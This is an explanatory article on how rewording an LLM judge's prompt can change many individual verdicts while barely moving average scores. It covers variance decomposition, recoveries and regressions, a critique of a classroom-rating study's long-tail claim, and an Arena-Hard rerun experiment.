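# Prompt brittleness in LLM judges: how a small average effect can hide large gains and losses on individual cases

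## What an LLM judge is and how a change of prompt can affect it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, classifies or compares texts according to written instructions. The texts are mostly answers from other language models, but they can also be essays or complaints. Researchers adopted the method because open-ended questions have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, credits *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) with making it the dominant way to evaluate answers to such questions. The 2023 paper reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

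The instructions are the judge prompt. A short one might read:

> You will see a customer's question and an answer to it. Score the answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Reply with the number only.

The judge evaluates one case, called an item, at a time. Suppose a customer asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the answer is "About six minutes from when the water boils, then cool it under the tap." The judge returns a 4, which is its verdict on that item. A few hundred verdicts give an aggregate score, such as a mean or an accuracy.

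Working judge prompts are longer. One in the 2023 paper tells the model to act as an impartial judge, check the answer against a reference answer, correct any mistakes, explain itself, and only then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a strict format. Each of those instructions could have been different. *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts such judges with reward models, which learn from examples of human preference to output a number. A reward model's criteria come from its training data, so there is no wording to change.

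With the egg prompt, the judge scores a single answer. A judge can also see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, usually with the option of a tie. The two formats can give different results even with the same judge and answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 first scored answers separately from 0 to 100 and then compared them in pairs. In 3,662 pairs, both answers got the same score, although the study's reference standard favoured one of them. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of those pairs, with 78.5% accuracy.

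### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, has a judge compare each candidate model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, then turns the verdicts into a single score. The leaderboard doesn't show the individual comparisons.

In training, by contrast, each verdict becomes a piece of data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses to each request and had another model score them under a judge prompt for helpfulness or one for safety. It labelled the top-scoring response "chosen" and the bottom one "rejected", then trained its model on the pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) built more than 12,000 pairs for its smaller model in much the same way, with no human preference labels. If a reworded judge prompt swaps the best and worst response to a request, the model trains on the reverse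 of the intended preference, regardless of how the average score changes.

Developers also use automatic graders in release checks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "LLM-based grading models" that check whether the model's output breaks the company's safety policies. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. In these checks, a few missed violations may matter more than the average result.

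### What a new prompt can do

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues that "the judge" is really "the model-prompt pair". In its test, two judge models each compared answers to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times under each of two prompts meant to be equivalent. One prompt opened with "You are an impartial judge". The other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. In 5 of the 20 model-question pairs, the majority verdict went to a different answer when the prompt changed. Twenty pairs are too few to estimate a general rate, and the added instructions mean that the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

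A prompt change can shift all verdicts by the same amount. Adding "be strict" to the egg prompt, for example, might lower every score by one. The judge is then less lenient, but the items keep their order, so the drop matters only to someone who compares the scores with older ones or with a fixed pass mark.

A change of prompt can also move different items in different directions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of Arena-Hard answers under eight sets of instructions. When she replaced the usual criteria with ones that put accuracy first, the candidate's score moved by half a point on a 100-point scale, well within the uncertainty. Yet the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 26.9% of items.

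A new prompt may also change verdicts no more than rerunning the old one would. Judges give somewhat different verdicts on identical reruns, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge classified 299 conversations under two prompts that differed in output format and in whether the reasoning came first. It gave the same verdict on 275. The paper attributes the other 24 to noise on ambiguous conversations, since no one kind of change dominated. That is plausible, but the comparison used only one run of each prompt, so it can't distinguish noise from a prompt effect that changes verdicts in both directions.

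Real changes often mix these patterns. Yorke's most disruptive edits had the judge return only a label, without reasoning. One of these edits turned 31.4% of items into ties and switched the winner on only 4.0%. It also lowered the candidate's score by about four points, which on its own looks like the judge simply became less lenient.

### The score as a sum

A simple equation keeps the patterns apart. For item $i$, judge prompt $p$ and run $r$:

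$$Y_{ipr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_p + (\alpha\phi)_{ip} + \rho_{ipr}$$

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a longer version with terms for temperature and for the judge model. With both of those fixed, this much is left:

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, across all items and prompts.
- $\alpha_i$ is the item's own contribution: a good answer scores above the mean whichever prompt the judge has.
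- $\phi_p$ is the prompt's contribution, the same for every item. A strict prompt has a negative one.
- $(\alpha\phi)_{ip}$ is the prompt-by-item interaction: what this prompt does to this item beyond what it does to items in general.
- $\rho_{ipr}$ is rerun noise, which differs each time the same prompt meets the same item.

Now replace prompt $p$ with prompt $q$. The item's own contribution drops out, and its score changes by

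$$(\phi_q - \phi_p) + \big[(\alpha\phi)_{iq} - (\alpha\phi)_{ip}\big] + \text{noise}.$$

The bracket averages to zero over the items by definition, because any part of the interaction that all items share is already included in $\phi$. The change in the mean score therefore measures only the first term, plus whatever noise is left after averaging. It would be the same whether the bracket were zero for every item or very large for half of them.

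Two items are enough to show it. Take the egg answer again, and add a customer who asks when the Berlin Wall fell and gets the answer "1989." Suppose the helpfulness prompt gives both a 4. A second prompt asks for accuracy and completeness instead. The egg answer drops to 3, because it ignores the size of the egg, and the bare date rises to 5. With no rerun noise, the sums are:

| Item and prompt | Overall mean | Item | Prompt | Interaction | Score |
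|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg, helpfulness | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 4 |
| Egg, accuracy | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Berlin Wall, helpfulness | 4 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Berlin Wall, accuracy | 4 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 5 |

Every value in the prompt column is zero. Both verdicts changed, but someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that the wording made no difference.

The hard part in practice is telling the interaction from the noise. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, imagine two judges that each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses at random on every call, whatever the prompt. The second always chooses A with half the prompts and always chooses B with the other half. Telling them apart requires repeated calls with the same prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about a sum of this kind. A single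 run can't separate the highest-order interaction from the leftover noise, so the study runs everything three times. *Brittlebench* (2026), which varies the prompts given to models under test rather than to judges, has one run per combination and so treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

The equation fits numerical scores better than labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models how an item's quality becomes a rating. In this model, each item has one underlying quality, and each prompt has its own thresholds at which the rating rises by one level. Prompts also differ in how sharply they separate good items from bad. If a new prompt raises every threshold by the same small amount, only items close to a threshold change rating, so even a uniform shift in strictness can affect verdicts unevenly.

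### Recoveries, regressions and churn

When the correct verdicts are known, we can count the recoveries and regressions that a change of prompt causes. A recovery is an item that the judge got wrong under the old prompt and right under the new one, and a regression is the reverse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) defines the net change as recoveries minus regressions, and churn as recoveries plus regressions.

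Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items. A new prompt corrects 9 of its 20 errors and introduces 8 new ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, but 17 verdicts have changed. A prompt that corrected one error and introduced none would also have raised accuracy to 81%. From this starting point, a one-point gain could come from any odd number of changes from 1 to 39.

Mitra and Mahmud found nearly the same effect, though they changed the prompt for a model doing the task itself rather than for a judge. They had GPT-4o-mini decide whether statements counted as hearsay under US law. Of 49 items, a revised prompt corrected 8 wrong answers and made 9 right answers wrong, so more than a third of the outcomes changed while accuracy fell by one item, or two percentage points.

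Often nobody knows the right verdicts, and then churn is the share of items whose verdict changes. Even when there is an answer key, this share can differ from the share of gains and losses, because on a five-point scale a judge can move from one wrong score to another. Some verdicts would also change if the same prompt were run again, and the share that do is called the rerun disagreement. The excess change rate is the churn between two prompts minus the average of their rerun disagreements. For Yorke's accuracy-first criteria, 26.9% of outcomes changed and the reruns averaged about 20%, which leaves an excess of 6.7 points. The wording did have an effect, but it was far smaller than the raw change rate.

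### The 2024 study, and three kinds of long tail

Researchers knew that a change of prompt could alter many individual answers while barely moving the average before anyone measured this carefully in judges. A survey by Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023), *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, listed "prompt brittleness" as an open problem. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 with 24 variations of the prompt on 11 tasks, nearly all of them text classification. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, but its accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. Most small variations left accuracy similar. The study relied on temperature zero to make outputs repeatable, which may not have fully worked, so some of those 500 answers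 might have changed even if the same prompt had been rerun. The models were also labelling texts rather than grading another model's work. Studies in 2025 and 2026 tested judges and began to separate the effect of the prompt from this noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares 25 judges' agreement across reworded prompts with each judge's agreement with itself when the same prompt is repeated, and finds that rewording reduces agreement somewhat on all four of its tasks.

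People can mean quite different things when they say that prompt effects have a "long tail", with most values small and a few very large.

A single change of prompt may leave most verdicts alone and move a few of them a lot. Yorke's data show a related pattern across seven alternatives to the default instructions, with some items changing outcome more often than others. Of 496 items, 162 kept their default outcome under all seven alternatives, and 30 changed under all seven. These counts compare single runs, so they include some noise.

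Most changes to a prompt's wording may barely affect a model's results, while a few affect them greatly. In the Butterfly Effect study, ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 78.5% whether the prompt opened with a greeting, ended in thanks or promised a tip. Under two "jailbreaks", texts written to get round a model's safety refusals, it fell to 6.3% and 4.1%, mostly because the model refused to answer. How large the worst effects look therefore depends on which prompts are included. Nobody would put a jailbreak in a judge prompt by accident, and without the jailbreaks, the lowest accuracy for any variation was 73.2%.

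Finally, the tail may describe the uncertainty of an estimate. If a researcher tries five prompts and calculates how much scores vary between them, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.4 to about 8 times the calculated value, even if the true effects are normally distributed. The interval extends that high because five prompts are too few to rule out a wording with a large effect, and it isn't evidence that such a wording exists. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) uses language models' ratings of school lessons to estimate how much of the variation in errors comes from the prompt. Estimates like this carry the same kind of uncertainty, and more items or reruns won't remove it if the number of prompts stays small.

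## The classroom study that found a small typical prompt effect with a long tail

Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate transcripts of American mathematics lessons under three kinds of judge prompt, then measured the ratings' errors against what the students went on to learn. Their central estimate is that the choice of prompt accounts for 2% of the variation in the errors, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. They read the wide interval as a sign of brittleness, meaning that most prompts do little but an occasional one adds a lot of error. That reading holds only if the long tail reflects differences between prompts, rather than uncertainty about the estimate.

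### Rating the lessons

The transcripts come from a study by the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, which observed about 350 teachers of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics in four US school districts over three years. Its data set is one of very few that combine lesson transcripts, expert ratings of the teaching and students' test results. The experts scored videos of the lessons on two established rubrics, one for mathematics teaching (63 raters) and one for general classroom quality (19 raters). The models were given only a segment of the transcript.

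Each model rated seven aspects of teaching. Hardy and Kim used four of them in the main comparison with learning: behaviour management, the quality of classroom dialogue, imprecise mathematical language, and how well the teacher deals with students' errors. The rubrics call each aspect an "item", but "rubric item" is safer because "item" alone could be confused with the transcript being judged.

The three prompt families came from earlier work by Wang and Demszky. The base prompt contains the transcript, a definition of the rubric item in a sentence or two, and an instruction to give a number. The second family adds detail about the scale. For imprecise language, for example, a 1 means a brief slip that doesn't obscure the mathematics, and a 3 means imprecision that runs through most of the segment or obscures its mathematics. The third family uses chain of thought, with the model reasoning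 step by step before it gives a rating. The families differ in what the judge is told and what it has to write, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of swapping one phrase for a synonym.

All the models ran at temperature zero, once per combination. That produced 103,148 ratings, or about 300 for each combination of model, rubric item and prompt.

Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with the experts' scores and with "value-added" measures of learning, which estimate how much a teacher's students learned in a year beyond what their earlier results and circumstances would predict. For each pair of lessons, they checked whether the model's ratings and the comparison measure ranked the same lesson higher. Kendall's tau summarises these checks. It is 1 if the two orderings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

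The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts did not track learning gains any better, and their ratings often correlated negatively with those gains. Chain-of-thought prompts did not measurably improve agreement with the experts or with the learning gains. Neither did using "reasoning" models such as DeepSeek-R1 instead of another model built on the same base. The prompts therefore made little difference on average, though their effects may have varied across individual cases.

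### Splitting up the error

To find out where the errors came from, Hardy and Kim first put ratings and learning gains on a common scale, by subtracting the mean and dividing by two standard deviations. Then they took the difference and squared it. For transcript $c$, rubric item $i$, model $m$ and prompt $p$, the error is

$$e_{cimp} = (X_{cimp} - Y_c)^2,$$

where $X$ is the rating and $Y$ the learning gain. Suppose a teacher's students gained one standard deviation more than average, which is 0.5 on this scale, and a model rated the lesson one standard deviation below average, or −0.5. The difference is −1 and the error is 1. If another prompt raises the rating to the average, 0, the error falls to 0.25. The learning gain has no subscript for the rubric item, model or prompt: it belongs to the teacher and the year, and every rating of the segment faces the same target.

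The design is "crossed", meaning that every model rates every transcript on every rubric item under every prompt, so a researcher can compare prompts and models on the same cases. A prompt's average error across all models, transcripts and rubric items shows its general effect. The average error for one model under one prompt shows whether the two do better or worse together than their separate averages would suggest, and a researcher can analyze larger combinations the same way. Educational researchers developed this approach, called generalizability theory, to work out how much of a test score reflects the person tested and how much comes from the rater, the task or the day.

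The full sum is a longer version of the equation for scores, now applied to errors:

$$e_{cimp} = \mu + \underbrace{\nu_c + \nu_i + \nu_m + \nu_p}_{\text{one source}} + \underbrace{\nu_{ci} + \nu_{cm} + \nu_{cp} + \cdots}_{\text{two sources}} + \underbrace{\nu_{cim} + \nu_{cip} + \nu_{cmp} + \nu_{imp}}_{\text{three sources}} + \varepsilon_{cimp}$$

The model has fifteen terms: four single sources, six pairs, four triples, and a last term that combines the four-way interaction with random noise, because each combination has only one rating. The model treats the values of each term as draws from a normal distribution with its own variance. A term's variance share is its variance divided by the sum of all fifteen variances.

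Hardy and Kim estimated the shares with Bayesian methods, which produce a distribution of plausible values (the posterior) for each share. The table lists each posterior's median and the narrowest range that contains 95% of it.

| Source of variation in squared error | Median share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric item | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.62 |
| Model | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Prompt | 0.02 | 0 to 0.58 |
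| Transcript | 0.02 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Model × prompt | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Prompt × transcript | 0.00 | 0 to 0 |
| Model × rubric item × transcript | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| All four together, plus noise | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.29 |

(Six smaller terms are missing from the table, and the medians of skewed distributions don't have to add up to 1 in any case.)

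The prompt's most probable share is 0.00, its median 0.02 and its mean 0.08. A mean four times the median is typical of a long right tail. Hardy and Kim infer from the tail that some prompting techniques can occasionally add a lot of error while contributing nothing on average. They conclude that changing the prompt can produce "wins" on a few cases while making others worse, and they warn against expecting a dramatic improvement from a new prompt to carry over to new situations.

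The conclusion combines the claim that a few prompts are much worse than the rest with the claim that the same change of prompt helps some cases and harms others. The 0-to-0.58 interval is weak evidence for the first claim and isn't relevant to the second.

### Why three prompts produce a long tail

The long tail here describes the uncertainty in Hardy and Kim's estimate of how much prompt effects vary across the wider population of prompts they had in mind. They based that estimate on three prompts.

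The range given earlier for five prompts comes from an idealised calculation, and with three prompts the same calculation gives a far wider one. Suppose the effects of $k$ prompts are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose a researcher can measure each effect perfectly. If $s^2$ is the variance calculated from the $k$ effects, then $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Rearranging gives a 95% interval for the true variance:

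$$\frac{(k-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \;\le\; \sigma^2 \;\le\; \frac{(k-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}.$$

With three prompts, there are two degrees of freedom, and the two chi-square values are 7.38 and 0.0506. The interval therefore runs from $0.27\,s^2$ to $39.5\,s^2$, and its upper end is about 146 times its lower end. For the study's sixteen models, which give fifteen degrees of freedom, the values are 27.5 and 6.26. That interval runs from $0.55\,s^2$ to $2.4\,s^2$, and its upper end is about 4.4 times its lower end.

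The upper end is so high because three draws from a wide distribution sometimes land close together by chance. About one time in forty, their sample variance is less than a thirty-ninth of the distribution's variance.

The same arithmetic gives rough intervals for the variance shares. Take each median share as if it were the observed spread, hold all the other variances fixed, and apply the chi-square limits:

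| Source | Levels | Median share | Interval reported by Hardy and Kim | Idealised interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.58 | 0.01 to 0.45 |
| Rubric item | 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.62 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
| Model | 16 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.15 |

This rough calculation ignores the other uncertainties and the Bayesian modeling, so its intervals are somewhat too narrow. Still, it comes fairly close to the reported intervals using only the number of levels and a normal distribution. The rubric items are a useful control because there are only four of them, and their interval extends even higher than the one for prompts. The median share for models is close to that for rubric items, but the interval is much shorter because there are sixteen models.

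Statisticians have long known about the problem. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) used data from eight schools on coaching programmes for the SAT, an American college admission test. Gelman estimated how much the effect of coaching differed between schools, expressed as a standard deviation in test points. With all eight schools, the posterior was mostly below 20, with a slight tail above that. With only the first three, the posterior had an extremely long right tail, reaching values too high to be reasonable for a test on which the whole effect of coaching could hardly exceed 300 points. Gelman comments that a heavy tail is to be expected with so few groups, and that with fewer than three, the posterior under the prior he used would not have a finite total.

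Gelman's remedy was to use a better prior, which is the assumption about which values are plausible before the data come in. With only a few groups, the prior strongly influences the upper tail. He had started with a flat prior, under which every value is equally plausible. For the three schools, he replaced it with one that falls off gradually beyond about 50 points, and much of the unrealistic tail disappeared. He recommends doing this when there are fewer than about five groups.

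Hardy and Kim used a prior from the family that Gelman recommends, a half-*t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, but left its scale at the software's default of 2.5, which is very wide for these data. On their scale, ratings and gains each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If they were normally distributed and unrelated, the squared errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The prior puts half its weight on values above 1.9 for the standard deviation of the prompt effects alone, so it does little to limit the upper tail. Hardy and Kim also refitted the model with a non-Bayesian method and got similar point estimates. This supports the medians but can't confirm the tail, which isn't a point estimate.

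A second analysis in the appendix, which keeps the sign of the error, supports the same conclusion. With four rubric items, the prompt's share has a median of 0.00 and an interval from 0 to 0.50. With all seven, the median is still 0.00, but the interval runs only to 0.23. Both runs used the same three prompt families. Part of the drop occurs because the rubric items' own share rises from 0.03 to 0.29, leaving less for everything else. Adding three aspects of teaching roughly halved the upper end of the interval, so the upper end doesn't show how bad prompts can get.

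Another problem with reading the tail as a population of dangerous prompts is that the decomposition assumes prompt effects are normally distributed. The fitted distribution can be narrow or wide, but it can't represent hundreds of harmless prompts and a handful of terrible ones, whatever the model's posterior looks like.

The wide interval justifies caution about untried prompts. Hardy and Kim are right not to assume from three similar results that a fourth prompt will behave the same way. But they also give a general rule that a small median with a wide interval indicates brittle prompt behaviour. By that rule, almost any study with three prompts and a small observed difference would find brittleness, and the rubric items would count as brittle too.

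Gelman distinguishes the spread in the whole population of effects from the spread among the levels actually tested, which researchers can usually estimate much more precisely. The spread among the tested levels is enough for choosing between these three prompt families, but anyone who plans to write a new prompt needs the population spread, which three prompts are too few to estimate well. Estimating it also means treating the three families as a random sample, but Wang and Demszky picked them as distinct strategies. They may therefore differ more than three rewordings of one prompt would, or less than three prompts from different authors.

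### Evidence that the same prompt helps some lessons and harms others

The interaction between model, prompt and transcript is much better evidence of uneven effects. Its median share is 0.14, seven times that of the prompt alone.

Suppose chain of thought makes one model's errors smaller on a lesson about fractions and larger on a lesson about area, and does the reverse for another model. Its average effect could then be zero for each model and for each lesson, even though it changes how well a particular model does on a particular lesson. The study's results show a similar pattern. The share for prompt by transcript is 0.00, so there seems to be no kind of lesson for which a given prompt helps or harms all the models alike. A developer who finds that a new prompt has spoiled certain verdicts from one judge therefore learns little about which verdicts it would spoil with another.

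The few-levels problem is much milder for this term because thousands of combinations of model, prompt and transcript contribute to the estimate. The interval, 0.04 to 0.17, excludes zero. Its low end is probably due partly to the long tails of the other terms. The shares must add up to 1, so when the prompt or the rubric item takes up 60% of the total, the other shares shrink. The evidence still comes from three prompts, so it describes how unevenly these three act.

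Rerun noise is also an unlikely explanation. The model rated each rubric item in response to a separate prompt, and the three-way term captures only errors shared across rubric items on the same transcript. Noise that differs between responses would mostly end up in the final term, with the four-way interaction. That term has a median share of 0.24 and includes the most specific prompt effects, such as a prompt that changes one model's rating of one aspect of one lesson. The design provides no way to separate these effects from noise.

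A subtler problem is that squared errors would show an interaction between model, prompt and transcript even if each prompt only made a model stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every transcript, with that amount varying by model. Suppose a model rates one lesson 0.5 above its learning gain and another 0.5 below, so both squared errors are 0.25. A new prompt makes the model slightly more lenient and raises both ratings by 0.2. The squared error then rises to 0.49 for the first lesson and falls to 0.09 for the second, although both ratings moved by the same amount.

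The signed errors help to settle this. Hardy and Kim define them as $|X-Y|\,(X-Y)$, which keeps the squared size but is positive when the model rates too high and negative when it rates too low. In the example, the signed errors both rise, from +0.25 to +0.49 and from −0.25 to −0.09, or by 0.24 and 0.16. A general shift in leniency would therefore appear mostly in the model-by-prompt term, which all transcripts share. That term has a share of just 0.01, while the three-way interaction has 0.13, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.16. Leniency can explain only a small part of the interaction. Most of it must come from ratings that move by different amounts, or in different directions, on different lessons.

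The size of the effect remains unclear. When Hardy and Kim added the other three rubric items, the share of the three-way interaction fell from 0.13 to 0.04, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.06 that doesn't overlap the original one. The larger share for rubric items explains some of the fall, but would have lowered the figure only to about 0.10 on its own. The rest suggests that how far a prompt moves a whole lesson depends on which aspects of teaching the judge has to rate. The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one, because the three extra items were left out of the main study and didn't go through the same checks. But the fall does show that the 14% figure isn't fixed across LLM judges, or even for these 16 models.

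Hardy and Kim also infer "wins" and losses from variances without counting them. A share of 0.14 could come from small changes on nearly every lesson or large changes on a few, so "a few cases" is a guess about how the effect is distributed. They have posted the models' outputs online, so other researchers could easily count the lessons where the error rose or fell for each model and pair of prompts, and measure by how much. They would need new runs to find out how many of those changes would also appear when rerunning the same prompt.

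Another passage in the same appendix seems to conflict with this, describing the shifts that prompts cause as "largely additive and limited in magnitude". In a model like this one, "additive" normally means that a prompt adds the same amount everywhere, rather than helping some cases and harming others. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, where the median share of the prompt alone is 0.02, while the medians of the interactions that involve the prompt add up to 0.22, even without the mixed final term.

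The context suggests a narrower meaning, that other prompts of the same general kind are unlikely to bring a large overall improvement. The small average effect is consistent with that, though it comes from only three prompts. It doesn't rule out large changes on single lessons, which cancel when averaged. In the published abstract, from July 2026, Hardy and Kim say that the choice of model and/or prompt "only reliably accounts for 15%" of the misalignment error. The word "reliably" is important here. Three-way terms that involve the transcript as well as the model or prompt have medians adding up to 0.35, but an improvement on one set of lessons through those terms gives no reason to expect the same on the next set.

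### Why combining models made matters worse

If different models and prompts make different errors on the same lesson, averaging their ratings should cancel some of the error. Hardy and Kim tried two kinds of ensemble. One averaged the models' ratings, giving more weight to models that scored higher on a test of teaching knowledge. The other kept only the lessons that all the models in the ensemble rated the same.

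Both kinds of ensemble often tracked learning gains less well than individual models did. For the rubric item on dealing with students' errors, the median tau between ratings and learning gains was about −0.15 for individual models and −0.28 for the weighted ensembles, a statistically significant drop. For behaviour management, tau for the unanimous ensembles was below −0.2, lower than for most single models.

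The variance decomposition helps to explain this. When someone averages over $n_m$ models and $n_p$ prompts, the part of the error that belongs to a model or prompt shrinks, and the part that all of them share stays the same size. Hardy and Kim express this as a reliability for the shared error on a given rubric item and transcript:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{ci}}{\sigma^2_{ci} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{cim}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{cip}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{cimp}}{n_m n_p}}$$

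With one model and one prompt, the median shares imply that about 0.08 of the apparent error on a given lesson is shared across setups, and the rest is specific to the setup. With 16 models and three prompts, Hardy and Kim report a shared fraction of 0.66. It is higher because averaging removes most of the differences between setups. If the models' shared judgement is negatively correlated with learning gains, averaging will make that negative correlation stronger.

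The result for unanimous ensembles is harder to interpret than the one for weighted ensembles. The lessons on which all the models agree aren't a random selection, so comparing unanimous ensembles with individual models partly compares different lessons. Either way, agreement between judges didn't indicate a correct verdict in this study, and averaging can only correct errors that the judges don't share.

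### Learning gains as a yardstick

All of these figures measure error against learning gains, which are a very noisy target for a judgement about part of one lesson. The value-added measure covers a teacher's whole year, while the model is given a short stretch of it, without pictures, and rates one aspect. Hardy and Kim compare the precision of value-added measures to that of predicting a baseball pitcher's results from one year to the next, and the judge's task to making that prediction after watching a few innings of a single game.

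Before the main study, the researchers checked whether the human experts' ratings were related to the gains and found weak relationships. Tau was 0.12 for imprecise language (scored so that more precise teaching counts as better), 0.07 for behaviour management, and 0.02 for both classroom dialogue and dealing with errors. Three of the four rubric items passed all seven tests for a real relationship. Dealing with errors, where the ensembles did badly, passed five. Earlier research that combined many expert ratings per teacher also found weak correlations of 0.09 for the mathematics rubric and 0.18 for the general one.

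So a large squared error needn't mean that the judge misread the lesson. It may have rated the teaching as an expert would, and the teaching may have had little to do with that year's test results. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the error shared by all the models is mixed up with error in the measure of learning. They also ran a parallel decomposition on the experts' ratings, in which the rubric item and its interaction with the transcript accounted for 59% of the variation in squared error, against about 15% for the models. The experts' errors depended mainly on which aspect of teaching they were rating, while the models' errors were spread over interactions with the model and the prompt, which Hardy and Kim take as a sign of instability. The contrast is plausible, but the 59% depends heavily on the spread between four rubric items and is reported without an interval.

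The noise also affects whether a change in rating counts as a win or a loss. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's rating of a lesson from 0 to 0.3. If the measured gain is 0, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.09, and the change looks like a loss. But if the class had a bad day at the test and the teacher's true contribution was 0.4, the error actually fell from 0.16 to 0.01. The ratings moved whatever the true contribution was, and the interaction is good evidence that they moved unevenly. It is much less certain which lessons the new prompt judged better and which it judged worse.

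## How changed verdicts cancel out in an average score

A change in accuracy reflects only the difference between recoveries and regressions, while churn is their sum, so many verdicts can change while accuracy barely moves. Perfect cancellation is rare, but chance alone produces near-cancellation. If $M$ verdicts change, and each change is equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, the two counts typically differ by about $\sqrt{M}$. With 100 changes among 500 items, that is about 10 items, or two points of accuracy. With 1,000 changes among 5,000 items, it is about 32 items, or 0.6 points. Churn is 20% in both cases, but it is harder to notice in the average of the larger test set, because adding items makes the average steadier without making individual verdicts steadier.

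When nobody knows the right verdicts, the same arithmetic applies to moves towards one answer or the other. Yorke's study is of this kind.

### Eight setups and their reruns

Yorke's study used 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 requests, 253 about coding and 247 about mathematics. The candidate answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline answers from its o3-mini, and both sets stayed fixed throughout. GPT-4.1 judged every pair twice, once in each order, because judges often favour an answer for its position. Each time it chose one of five labels, which ranged from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with a tie in the middle.

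Yorke turned the labels into numbers from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the candidate, and averaged each item's numbers across the two answer orders. An item is a win if its average is above zero, a loss if below, and a tie if exactly zero. Suppose the judge calls the candidate slightly better when its answer comes first and calls a tie when it comes second. The average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, so the candidate wins the item. The aggregate score is 50 plus 25 times the mean of these averages over all items, and a score of 50 is a draw.

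The eight setups combine three choices:

- **Criteria.** Arena-Hard's own criteria tell the judge to write its own answer first, then to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity. The accuracy-first criteria rank a more correct answer above a more helpful one, and don't ask the judge for its own answer.
- **Output.** The judge either reasons before giving its label or gives the label alone.
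- **Framing.** The judge either gets no description of the task or reads that the request comes from a coding-assistance task, which is false for the mathematics items.

The default setup uses Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description. Yorke ran every setup twice at temperature zero and the default a third time. All runs took place on one day in October 2026 and used one fixed version of GPT-4.1. All but four of the 17,000 calls returned a usable label, which left 496 items with an outcome in all 17 runs.

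The default's three runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes differed between two runs. From the first run to the second, 105 items changed, 56 towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline. The gap of seven is well within the typical gap of about ten ($\sqrt{105}$) for changes in random directions.

The table compares the other setups with the default. The last column is the excess change rate, in percentage points.

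| What differs from the default | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Setup's own rerun disagreement | Excess change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy-first criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy-first and description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only and description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
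| Accuracy-first and label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

The accuracy-first criteria changed the outcome of about 134 items. An outcome changes only if the item's average moves by at least half a point, which shifts the aggregate score by at least 0.025 points. If all 134 averages had moved in the same direction by that minimum, the aggregate score would have shifted by more than three points. It actually shifted by half a point, with a 95% interval from −1.90 to +0.95.

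Label-only output lowered the score, and ties rose from 18.5% of items to 43.5%, but the size of the shift is still a poor guide to how many outcomes changed. Label-only output combined with the accuracy-first criteria lowered the score slightly less than label-only output alone, but the share of outcomes that changed was five percentage points higher.

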